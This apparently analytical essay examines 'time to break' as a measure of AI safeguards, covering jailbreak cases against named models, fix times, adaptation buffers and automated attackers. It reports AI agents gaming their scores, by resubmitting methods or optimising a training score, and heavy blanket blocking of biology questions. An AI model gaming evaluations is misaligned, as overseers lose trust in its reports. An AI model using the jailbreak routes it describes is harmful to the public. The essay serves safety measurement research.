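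The definition of a jailbreak can also change the time to break. In disputing Pliny's claim about Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to give meaningful help with high-risk activities, such as developing bioweapons. That definition is reasonable for judging danger, but it is stricter than one that counts any prohibited answer. Anthropic also lists subjects that Fable 5's cyber classifiers don't cover, including scams that involve no malware, cheating in games and stealing from cryptocurrency wallets. Separate classifiers block some of these, so a test of the cyber classifiers alone would not measure how long the others last.

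Testers can control for scope by choosing the list of harms before they begin and reporting a time for each. The shortest time is the most informative for a general claim about a product, because an attacker who wants any kind of harmful help will look for the kind that is easiest to get.

Blocking more requests is another way to gain time. A classifier scores each request, and the company sets the threshold at which requests are blocked. A stricter threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones (false refusals). Suppose attackers take 8 hours to break a classifier when it blocks 1 percent of harmless requests, and 60 hours when it blocks 10 percent. The company could report a more than sevenfold improvement after changing only the threshold. If it then built a new classifier that lasted 25 hours while blocking 1 percent of harmless requests, the new one would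 be much better than the old, but the published time would fall from 60 hours to 25.

Anthropic openly made this trade with Fable 5. Its classifiers also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin". It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, partly to contain jailbreaks. An attacker who gets slightly past the edge of the blocked area reaches only requests in the margin, and must get further to reach anything dangerous. The larger margin therefore adds protection, but it also means customers have more probably harmless requests blocked.

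Fable 5's safeguards restricted legitimate users most in biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model. A safeguard that blocks almost everything is bound to be hard to break, so Fable 5's long survival without a known universal jailbreak is less impressive in biology than it would be for a model that answered students' and doctors' questions.

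In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for the biology classifier and retrained it, and it reports that the number of biology questions going to the weaker model fell by about 85 percent. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go there. Anthropic checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and potentially harmful research, but it gives no time to break for either version. If experts need as long to break the new classifier as the old one, the update was a large improvement that would not appear in a record of times alone, but if they need far less time, part of the gain in usefulness came from weaker security.

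Repairs can also raise the false-refusal rate, as the fix for Amazon's technique did. An Anthropic spokesperson had already told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers to respond to new threats. A developer that responds to each jailbreak by blocking slightly more requests could show steadily longer times to break while making its product less useful.

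For these reasons, a time to break means little without the false-refusal rate at the same setting, measured on requests about the same subject as the attacks. Bansal, in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*, reports that a bounty program of over 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and that fewer than 5 percent of cases fell back to the weaker model. Those figures are secondhand, and even if they are right, the low average could hide heavy blocking in one field. If 3 percent of all requests were about biology and the classifier blocked all of them and nothing else, the overall rate would be only 3 percent. The average also includes requests that the company was right to block, so it isn't a false-refusal rate.

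The cleanest way to compare an old safeguard with a new one is to set both to block the same share of harmless requests in the domain under attack, then time how long each takes to break. Where that is impossible, a developer can publish times at two or three settings, so that readers can see whether the new safeguard lasts longer at each one or the developer has only chosen a stricter setting.

### Bans and other test conditions

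Most of the causes above can make a safeguard look stronger than it is. Exempting testers from account bans has the opposite effect.

Suppose a tester finds a universal jailbreak after 30 hours and 600 blocked requests. If the company bans customers after every 100 blocked requests, an ordinary attacker doing the same work would lose at least five accounts. If each replacement took three hours to set up, the working time would rise from 30 hours to 45. A careful attacker might also send requests more slowly to avoid attention, which would add days to the calendar time but little to the working time.

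The size of the correction depends on how quickly the company acts. If a company reviewed accounts only once a week, a fast attacker could finish on their first account, and the exemption would make no difference. The correction also depends on how hard it is to open a new account, so it would be larger for a company that checks identities than for one that asks only for an email address.

Clymer and colleagues propose adding a time penalty for each lost account. This would cover the time needed to replace the account, but not the change in how people behave when they risk losing one. Developers could measure both effects by randomly assigning testers to two groups and enforcing bans in only one. The difference between the groups' times would be the protection that bans provide against attackers as skilled as the testers.

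Other test conditions can make the task harder than it is in real life. Testers usually have a deadline and obey the law, while criminals can keep trying for months, buy jailbreaks from one another and use stolen accounts. Privileged access to the inside of a safeguard, however, saves testers time. Because some conditions lengthen the time to break and others shorten it, no single correction can convert a laboratory time into a real-world one. Keeping the conditions the same from one model to the next makes the times comparable, but only if the safeguards change in the layers being tested. If a developer's main improvement is faster detection of suspicious accounts, a test that exempts everyone from bans won't measure that improvement.

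## How much protection does a longer time to break give?

Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing company, rates safes by how long they withstand skilled attackers. It tests them under UL 687, ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), whose classes include TL-15 and TL-30. TL stands for "tool", and according to the retailer Safe & Vault Store, the number is how many minutes of net working time the safe must resist an attack with tools.

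The testers have advantages over a burglar. According to American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes*, they get the safe's drawings and engineering specifications, and about 20 minutes to plan. For a TL-15 rating, they use common hand and power tools, and they succeed if they open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through the door or front face, according to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*. Every safe in a class therefore faces similar attackers, with the same knowledge and the same definition of a break, which isn't yet true of AI safeguards.

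A TL-30 rating is only a lower limit on the time needed to break in, and it may cover only part of the safe. Testers attack only the door and front face in the basic classes, but they also attack the body in classes such as TL-30X6. A company that tests its safeguards only on biology leaves a similar gap.

A safe that takes thirty minutes to break into helps its owner because it gives guards time to respond to the alarm. If they arrive ten minutes after it goes off, burglars who need half an hour will fail. If nobody comes until Monday, the burglars have the whole weekend, and a TL-30 safe is hardly better than a TL-15.

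Schwartau (1999), in *Time Based Security*, a book on defending computer networks, built a general method on this idea. Schwartau states the rule as

P > D + R,

where P is the time that the protection holds, D is the time it takes to detect the attack, and R is the time it takes to react and stop it. In his example, a jewelry store has a window that gives no protection, so P is zero. Detection and the police response take 121 seconds in total, which is how long the robbers have inside. His article for Times Higher Education calls this the exposure time. It also describes protection as "unmeasurable" and recommends working on faster detection and reaction. Red teams can now give AI companies a rough value for P, but the companies publish very little about D and R.

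### Stopping one attacker

For an AI model, P includes both the time an attacker needs to find a jailbreak and the time they need to use it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) assumes that someone seeking a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. Suppose an attacker finds a jailbreak in seven hours and then needs three weeks of answers. A company that notices on the second day and closes the account on the third stops the project. The same response would come too late if the attacker needed only an afternoon of help to write malware.

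OpenAI says that classifiers reading GPT-5.6's activations can pause a reply while another system checks it, and that automated systems look for suspicious patterns across conversations. Accounts that cross a risk threshold may go to automated and sometimes human review, after which OpenAI can restrict or ban them. The reply check must be quick because the user is waiting, but a successful jailbreak gets past it. OpenAI doesn't report how long account reviews take, so outsiders can't tell whether they satisfy Schwartau's rule.

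Banning an account also stops only one person. Anyone else who has the jailbreak can keep using it until the company repairs the safeguard.

### The share of time a safeguard stands open

Suppose attackers take an average of B days to break a safeguard, and the company then takes an average of F days to notice the break and deploy a working repair. Attackers start again on the repaired version, and the cycle repeats. Over n cycles the safeguard is open for nF days out of n(B + F), so the share of time it stands open is

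F / (B + F).

Reliability engineers use the same formula for the share of time a machine is out of order. B has to be measured in calendar time and account for everyone who attacks the product, so the hours from an expert test can't be used in it directly.

The share depends only on the ratio of the two times, so halving the repair time has the same effect on it as doubling the time to break. In the two invented cases below, however, faster repair does more good than a longer time to break. In both cases, the safeguard lasts 30 days and the repair takes 10.

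The company can either make the safeguard last five days longer or repair it five days sooner. The longer time to break lowers the open share from 25 percent to 22 percent, while the faster repair lowers it to 14 percent. Without faster repairs, the safeguard would have to last 60 days to reach 14 percent.

If an attacker needs six days of continuous help from the model, halving the fix time protects better than doubling the time to break. Both bring the share of time the safeguard is open to 14 percent, but doubling the time to break leaves it open for ten days at a time, which is long enough for the attacker to finish, while halving the fix time leaves it open for only five.

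| Change | Time to break | Fix time | Share of time open | Open periods a year | Long enough for a six-day project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 days | 10 days | 25% | 9 | 9 |
| Safeguard lasts 5 days longer | 35 days | 10 days | 22% | 8 | 8 |
| Repair comes 5 days sooner | 30 days | 5 days | 14% | 10 | 0 |
| Safeguard lasts twice as long | 60 days | 10 days | 14% | 5 | 5 |

Real fix times vary, so a few open periods would last longer than average. An attacker who could pause and resume with the next jailbreak would also care more about total open time than the length of each period.

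Cutting a day from repairs gives more protection than adding a day to the time to break only when the safeguard usually lasts longer than the repair takes. If attackers need hours and the company needs weeks, the extra day of resistance helps more, but the safeguard is still open to attack nearly all the time. Suppose an attacker starts on each new version at once and works without stopping, and each repair takes 20 days. A safeguard that lasts ten minutes is then open 99.97 percent of the time and one that lasts seven hours is open 98.6 percent, so the public would hardly notice the 40-fold improvement in the time to break.

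The formula is optimistic in two ways. It assumes that nobody finds another jailbreak while the first is still open. If breaks arrive at random at a constant rate and the company repairs each one separately, the share becomes

1 − e^(−F/B),

which is 28 percent for the original safeguard instead of 25. The formula also assumes that a repaired safeguard lasts as long as the original did. If a repair blocks one wording and attackers find another the next day, the company has gained a day.

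### How long do repairs take?

There are very few dated repairs from 2025 and 2026. None of the cases below gives both the time to detect a break and the time to repair it.

| Case | Report of the break | Repair | What the dates establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's technique, Claude Fable 5 | June 11, 2026 | New classifier in place when the model returned on July 1 | About 20 days, with the model offline for most of them |
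| Findings of four private teams, GPT-5.6 | June 3, 2026, or later | Before launch on July 9 | At most 36 days each, all before public release |
| AISI's jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 | Several rounds before launch | OpenAI had worked on the reported ones by launch | No fix time |
| Universal jailbreak reported to xAI, now SpaceXAI | October 2025 | None known by August 3, 2026 | Possibly more than nine months |

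Fable 5 is the best-documented case, but the 20 days include negotiations with the government as well as engineering. The technique may also have existed before Amazon reported it. Suspending the model was a fast reaction in Schwartau's terms, but it also cut off every legitimate customer, so a company could hardly do this for every jailbreak.

The repair also increased false refusals, but the safeguards for the later Fable 5.1 produce 60 percent fewer false positives in cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. One reason is that Anthropic now lets customers use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Amazon's technique had mostly got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities, so much of what counted as a break in June would be permitted with Fable 5.1.

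Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary measures immediately after it confirms that a jailbreak is of the most severe kind, and to have a team watch its main reporting channels around the clock. This should shorten the reaction time, but the promise sets no limit on how long Anthropic may take to confirm the severity or how long users may wait for a full repair.

The xAI case comes from Rich Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote the AI Frontiers article on disclosure. He sent the company evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The company may have fixed the flaw without telling him. But a report that nobody reads doesn't lead to detection, however quickly the engineers could work once they knew.

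The companies probably have better figures. According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic's bounty program for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons forbids participants to disclose them without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all findings. Barton-Cooper and his coauthor, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, want an independent clearinghouse to publish the time to fix for each model. This would be useful and take little work, since a company that handles reports properly already knows when each one arrived and when it deployed the fix.

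### Where the comparison with safes fails

Burglars who want to open a hundred TL-30 safes have to break into each one separately, which would take at least 50 hours if each safe only just met its rating. A hundred people can use a jailbreak that took seven hours to develop without repeating that work, which averages about four minutes of work per person. Once the jailbreak has been shared, safety depends on how quickly it spreads and how soon the company repairs the safeguard.

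A jailbreak may also go unnoticed by the company, unlike a burglary, which leaves an open safe. Some attackers may be withholding jailbreaks and others may be using theirs quietly, and in either case the company wouldn't know it had anything to repair. Suppose a safeguard lasts 30 days on average, and the company repairs nine of every ten breaks in five days but misses the tenth for 300 days. The average fix time is then 34.5 days, and the safeguard is open to somebody 53 percent of the time. If the company counted only the breaks it knew about, it would report 14 percent.

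When a model's weights are released, the fix time is unlimited because developers can't repair the copies people have downloaded. Davies reports that open-weight models are also 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Even if developers closed that gap entirely, they would only delay the first break, which would then keep working on the downloaded copies.

A late response is also less useful than it is after a burglary. Police may still recover stolen jewels, but a company can't take back instructions that someone has already saved.

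### The adaptation buffer

The UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it has tested, but it argues that safeguards are valuable even if they don't hold indefinitely, because they delay misuse. It uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders know of or expect a dangerous capability and when malicious people can make practical use of it. Governments and companies can use this time to prepare.

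Toner makes a fuller version of the argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The best model at any time is very expensive to build, but the cost of matching a fixed level of ability falls quickly. Work that needs one of the world's largest computing clusters today may run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium to build, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Trying to permanently stop a capability from spreading would therefore become more intrusive and less effective every year. She recommends using the time before a capability spreads to strengthen defenses, for instance by helping operators of power grids and other infrastructure improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment.

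In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that controlling which systems people build and who gets them becomes harder as the number of developers grows. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread, by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them or remedying the damage.

The length of the buffer can be written as

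W + min(S, L),

where W is the warning that defenders get before the model's release, S is the time from release until a working jailbreak is widely available, and L is the time until people can get an equally capable model without effective safeguards. Suppose tests reveal a dangerous skill three months before release, and an open-weight model has the same skill six months after it. A safeguard that holds throughout gives a buffer of nine months. If a jailbreak spreads in the first week and the company never repairs it, the buffer is a little over three months. A safeguard that could last two years gives the same nine months as one that lasts six months, because the open model arrives first.

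In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, citing outside data, estimated that closed models led open ones by four to eight months. Safeguards on a leading closed model can add at most about that much time to the buffer, if open models also catch up on the dangerous task. Earlier warning of dangerous capabilities can add more time, and Toner recommends better forecasting of them as well as limited efforts to slow their spread.

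The buffer can last much longer than it takes an expert to break the defense. If one expert finds a universal jailbreak after seven hours and reports it, and the company fixes it before it spreads, dangerous help is still not widely available. Expert break times can therefore greatly understate the buffer. But if the company is slow to fix jailbreaks, a single public one can eliminate most of the buffer.

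The argument is sound, but its practical value depends on what defenders do with the time. They have made some use of it. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected organizations for defensive work, and OpenAI gives vetted defenders fuller access to GPT-5.6's cyber skills. OpenAI believes the model is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, but warns that this opportunity may shrink as models get better at attacking. Four to eight months may be enough to repair many known software flaws, but it is probably too short to replace old control systems in power stations or build new vaccine factories. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short to prevent catastrophe, especially if several new threats arrive together. Nobody has yet measured how much harm such a delay has prevented.

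### Turning to the least protected model

The main objection to relying on a few strong safeguards, made in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, is that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others. The security of the whole field therefore depends on the weakest capable models within reach. The cost of breaking leading models varies more than a hundredfold, so few attackers would have reason to persist with the hardest to break.

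How much protection a longer time to break gives depends on which models can help with the attacker's task. Suppose three models can, and their safeguards take seven hours, 30 minutes and ten minutes to break. An attacker who knows these times will choose the third model and need only ten minutes. Doubling the seven-hour time would add no protection, while raising the ten-minute time to 30 minutes would triple the time the attacker needs. But if only the model with the seven-hour safeguard can do the task, the attacker needs seven hours, and any increase in that model's time to break makes the attack take longer.

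Both halves of the example apply to Fable 5. If Anthropic is right that all eight other models it tried could write the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report, Fable 5's safeguards gave the public little protection against that task even before Amazon got past them. The safeguards matter far more for the hacking skills that Anthropic says no other company's model could match. The case for delay therefore survives the objection, but the delay lasts only while a well-protected model is ahead.

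Changing models also carries some risk for the attacker. FAR.AI describes a race in which the attacker tries to find a weak model before security staff notice the attempts. Companies would be more likely to notice in time if they warned one another. According to AI Frontiers, the Frontier Model Forum has arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share such information, but outsiders don't know how much they use the arrangement. It is also unclear whether the bounty programs' confidentiality terms allow someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models to tell all of them.

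*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* expresses optimism that weaker companies can catch up, since every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. For closed models such as Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, that is a good reason to spend additional money on the weakest safeguard instead of the strongest. That spending won't work for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights are already public. An attacker needs about 15 minutes and an old jailbreak to use DeepSeek's model for any harmful task it can do well enough, regardless of how long Claude or GPT would take to break.

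## Can research be steered by the time to break?

A team building a safeguard has to choose among many possible changes and needs to find out soon whether each one helped. A good measure for this purpose is quick and inexpensive, and gives similar results when repeated. It should also be hard to game, so that a change that raises the score also improves the safeguard.

These needs are greatest when AI agents do the research, because agents can try far more ideas than people can. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behavior, including giving in to jailbreaks, out of small open models. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. For each idea, an agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and received a score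 from several benchmarks that could each run in about half an hour. The agents tested roughly 150 methods per problem, at about $4 an hour per agent. If each score had required seven hours of attack by an expert paid $60 an hour, the 150 scores would have taken 1,050 hours and cost $63,000.

| Measure | Speed | Cost | Repeatability | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmark | Minutes to hours | Low | High | Moderate; developers can train on similar questions |
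| ASR on a fixed attack set | Minutes to hours | Low | High, if the judge and number of tries stay the same | Low; developers can train on the attacks |
| Working time to break | Minutes to months, and longer for better safeguards | High | Low; chance has a large effect, and attackers learn | Fairly high, if the attackers are independent and the false-refusal rate is fixed |
| Calendar time to break | Hours to months after release | Low for the developer, since outsiders do the work | Very low; each release happens once | Moderate; developers can't choose the attackers but can dispute or conceal breaks |

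A good score on a capability benchmark is more informative than a good score on a fixed set of attacks, though the two tests are equally convenient. A model that solves 90 percent of a set of new math problems will probably solve about 90 percent of similar ones, but a model that blocks 90 percent of a set of attacks may do much worse in use, because attackers look for whatever gets through and then repeat it.

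A fixed set also stops helping developers choose between good designs once models score near the top. On OpenAI's test of known prompt injections against connectors (links to outside services), GPT-5.1 scored 64.9 percent, GPT-5.2 scored 97.1 percent, and both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100 percent.

### Better safeguards take longer to test

Suppose a company's attackers work 2,000 hours a year in total, about one full-time job. The table shows how many designs they can test. By the earlier estimates, detecting a tenfold improvement takes about four independent breaks of each design, and detecting a twofold one takes about 34.

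| Average working time to break | Designs a year, one break each | Four breaks each | 34 breaks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 12,000 | 3,000 | About 350 |
| 7 hours | About 290 | About 70 | 8 |
| 3 months (500 hours) | 4 | 1 | One every 8.5 years |

If the three months are calendar time after a release, the company also gets only four results a year, unless it can expose several versions to attackers at once.

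The delay matters more when designs are quicker to build, because waiting for attackers then takes up a larger share of the research time. If a person needs eight hours to build a change, building it and breaking it once takes a little over eight hours with a ten-minute test and 15 hours with a seven-hour test, so the slower test cuts the pace by less than half. The same slower test would slow down an automated researcher that needs only 30 minutes to train each design about elevenfold.

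Success makes the wait longer. Suppose a safeguard starts at ten minutes, every change doubles the time to break, and the team times one break after each change. The first six doublings take 21 hours of attack in total and bring the safeguard to about 11 hours. The next six take 1,344 hours, or about eight months of full-time work. If Tₙ is the time to break after n doublings and t is the total time spent on testing, then

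Tₙ = T₀ + t/2.

Even though every change doubles the time to break, that time therefore grows only in proportion to the hours of testing. Real teams would do worse, since many of their changes don't help.

Chen and colleagues expect a similar problem in other safety research. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, so researchers would need many long runs to see whether a fix helped. They worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

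Teams can avoid some of the delay. Bad designs usually break early, so attackers can reject most of them quickly and run long tests only on the few that last. A team can also measure the time to a lesser break, such as the first harmful answer, or attack one layer of the safeguard at a time. These shortcuts help only if designs that do well on the quick test also do well on the slow one. That is far from certain, since the first minor break of Claude Fable 5 came within days, while no universal jailbreak is publicly known.

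### Automated attackers as a faster test

Automated attackers are a more general way to save time, because a company can run thousands of copies at once. Ten thousand chips could run OpenAI's 700,000-hour search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in about three days. At an assumed $1 an hour, the search would have cost $700,000, enough to pay an expert $60 an hour for almost six years.

The best jailbreak from that search barely reduced the model's skill. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0 percent of the CyberGym tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 percent without it. OpenAI's repairs stopped this jailbreak completely, but by then it was a static attack that did not adapt to them, and the UK AI Security Institute still found universal jailbreaks in every round of its own testing.

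The 700,000 hours also can't be used as a time to break, because OpenAI doesn't report how many of them passed before the first universal jailbreak was found, or how many more it took to find another after the repairs.

Automated tests can also be noisy when attackers get many attempts. OpenAI reports one such test as the model's worst-case success rate, and warns that this rate varies more at high budgets because both the model and the automated grader have to be right every time. If a grader wrongly marked one safe answer in a thousand as harmful, a perfect model would fail 63 percent of tests with 1,000 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's test, but the company treats the results as "directional rather than definitive".

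### How good are AI agents at breaking defenses?

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break published defenses without human help. The defenses protect image classifiers, so the results are only indirect evidence about safeguards against misuse. Of the 75 defenses, 51 use code from real research projects and 24 are versions rewritten for a teaching course to be easy to analyze. An agent succeeds if its altered images cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

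The best combination of agents broke 87 percent of the course defenses but only 37 percent of the real ones. According to *AutoAdvExBench*, Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75 percent of the course defenses and 13 percent of the real ones, while the later Claude Opus 4 broke 79 percent and 30 percent. A developer who tested the two models only on the easier course defenses would have missed most of the difference between them.

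An earlier version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reported that the agents cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defense, depending on the model. They took 24 to 56 hours to work through all 75 defenses on a machine with one graphics processor. That averages 19 to 45 minutes per defense, which is fast enough to use the agents while designing one.

However, an agent's failure to break a defense is weaker evidence than its success. In the earlier version, no model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old release of the software library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that release. A team that relied on the agents' scores could have mistaken those defenses for robust ones.

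Agents have probably improved a lot since then, but Carlini's *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* lists no attacking model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Later work on language models suggests how much agents can now do. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that write and improve attack programs, starting from a library of more than 30 existing methods. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content. The best program an agent wrote got past it on 80 percent of 40 harmful requests held back for testing, compared with 48 percent for the best existing method. Another program succeeded every time against the larger version of MetaSecAlign, where the best earlier method reached 82 percent after tuning.

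The agents mostly recombined known ideas, and their attacks need access to the model's weights, so outsiders couldn't use them directly against a closed model. A developer has its own models' weights and could run this kind of test on every new design. *Claudini* argues that surviving such a test should be the minimum for any claim of robustness. This minimum is reasonable, but people may still find breaks that the agents miss.

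*AutoDojo* (2026) provides a similar automated test for prompt injection. Five defenses almost completely stopped a standard attack on GPT-4o mini, but *AutoDojo*'s adaptive attack had some success against all of them except Progent. PIGuard blocked every standard attack but let through 28 percent of the adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 71 percent of the time against PIGuard on a different model, so two adaptive attacks can produce very different results against the same defense.

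### Tuning a safeguard to its attacker

If a team keeps the designs that last longest against one automated attacker, it will gradually select for designs that exploit that attacker's weaknesses. The attacker then becomes much like a fixed set of attacks, even though it adapts within each test.

OpenAI's work on prompt injection may be an example. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that adjusts its prompts based on the target's replies. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a varied group of defending models, rewarding it for each valid failure it caused, and then used it in training GPT-5.6. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

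The gain looks much smaller on another test. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that attackers with up to 15 attempts succeeded 20.0 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8 percent against GPT-5.5. We would expect this if OpenAI had fitted its model to its own attacker, but the result doesn't prove that, because the two tests may cover different kinds of injection and OpenAI's comparison model was probably older than GPT-5.5.

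Selecting the best of many designs also rewards luck. Imagine 150 equally strong safeguards, each with an average time to break of seven hours and a constant break rate. If a team times one break of each, the longest time will on average be

7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/150) ≈ 39 hours.

The team could report a more than fivefold improvement without having improved anything. Timing the winner again with new attackers would reveal the mistake.

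An automated researcher might learn to exploit this luck. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a better score. Resubmitting would raise scores far more if each score were a single break time, because single break times vary much more than the average of a few hundred benchmark questions. AI agents used as attackers can cheat too. In one *Claudini* run, the agent stopped finding real improvements after about 95 versions and began gaming its training score, which didn't improve its results on the requests held back for testing.

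Chen and colleagues' precautions would also suit research on safeguards. The agents never saw the test questions, and they had to improve on several benchmarks at once because gains on a single one didn't carry over to other tests. The team then chose among the leading methods using a benchmark the agents knew nothing about. For the final check, it used an audit that it hadn't used to make any of its choices.

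A company could similarly use several different kinds of automated attacker for everyday design work and a hidden one to choose among the best designs. A human team that had never seen the safeguard would then measure how long each finalist takes to break. With ten finalists, four breaks each and seven hours per break, this would take 280 hours of expert work. It would also be worth having people attack a few rejected designs to check that the automated attackers rank designs roughly as people do.

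Hidden attackers become less useful the more they are used, because each decision based on their results fits the safeguard to them a little more. Companies should therefore replace them on a schedule set in advance, and also run each new attacker on the old safeguards so that scores stay comparable. OpenAI's new round of automated attacks on GPT-6 Astra did part of this.

### Has automated research made safeguards harder to break?

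No public result from 2026 shows that automated research has made a safeguard last longer against independent attackers who adapt to it. For jailbreaks, the closest result comes from Chen and colleagues, whose agents trained a small model, Phi-4-mini, to resist three types of ready-made attack. The model also improved on a type the agents hadn't seen. In the final audit, another model invented new scenarios in conversations of up to five turns, and the agents' methods did better than no training on almost all of the ten problems. But Chen and colleagues don't report a sustained search for jailbreaks against the trained model.

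The training may also have made the model less useful. Its instruction-following score fell by roughly 10 points, but the team's capabilities check cannot reliably detect a drop that small.

Other automated defenses learn from attacks that get through. *CAITLYN* (2026) describes agents that write new rules after each missed prompt injection and discard rules that block too much. The new rules could block a new set of attacks, 72.5 to 80 percent of which had got through existing defenses, though the researchers had built that set themselves. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects new jailbreaks from the internet and research papers. It detected 93.1 percent of attacks at the input stage in a test with just over ten representative jailbreaks. Both systems could shorten the fix time, but these results don't show how long an attacker would need to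 find the next break.

Companies already use automated attackers to find weaknesses, then repair what they find. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this process for the company's browser agent. However, repairing known weaknesses is little evidence that the next attack will take longer to find.

Researchers could test this directly at low cost, because the code for Chen and colleagues' agents and for *Claudini*'s attacks is public and Phi-4-mini is an open model. They could run the same automated attackers on the model before and after its safety training, with equal computing budgets, and record how much compute the attackers use before they find the first universal jailbreak of each version.
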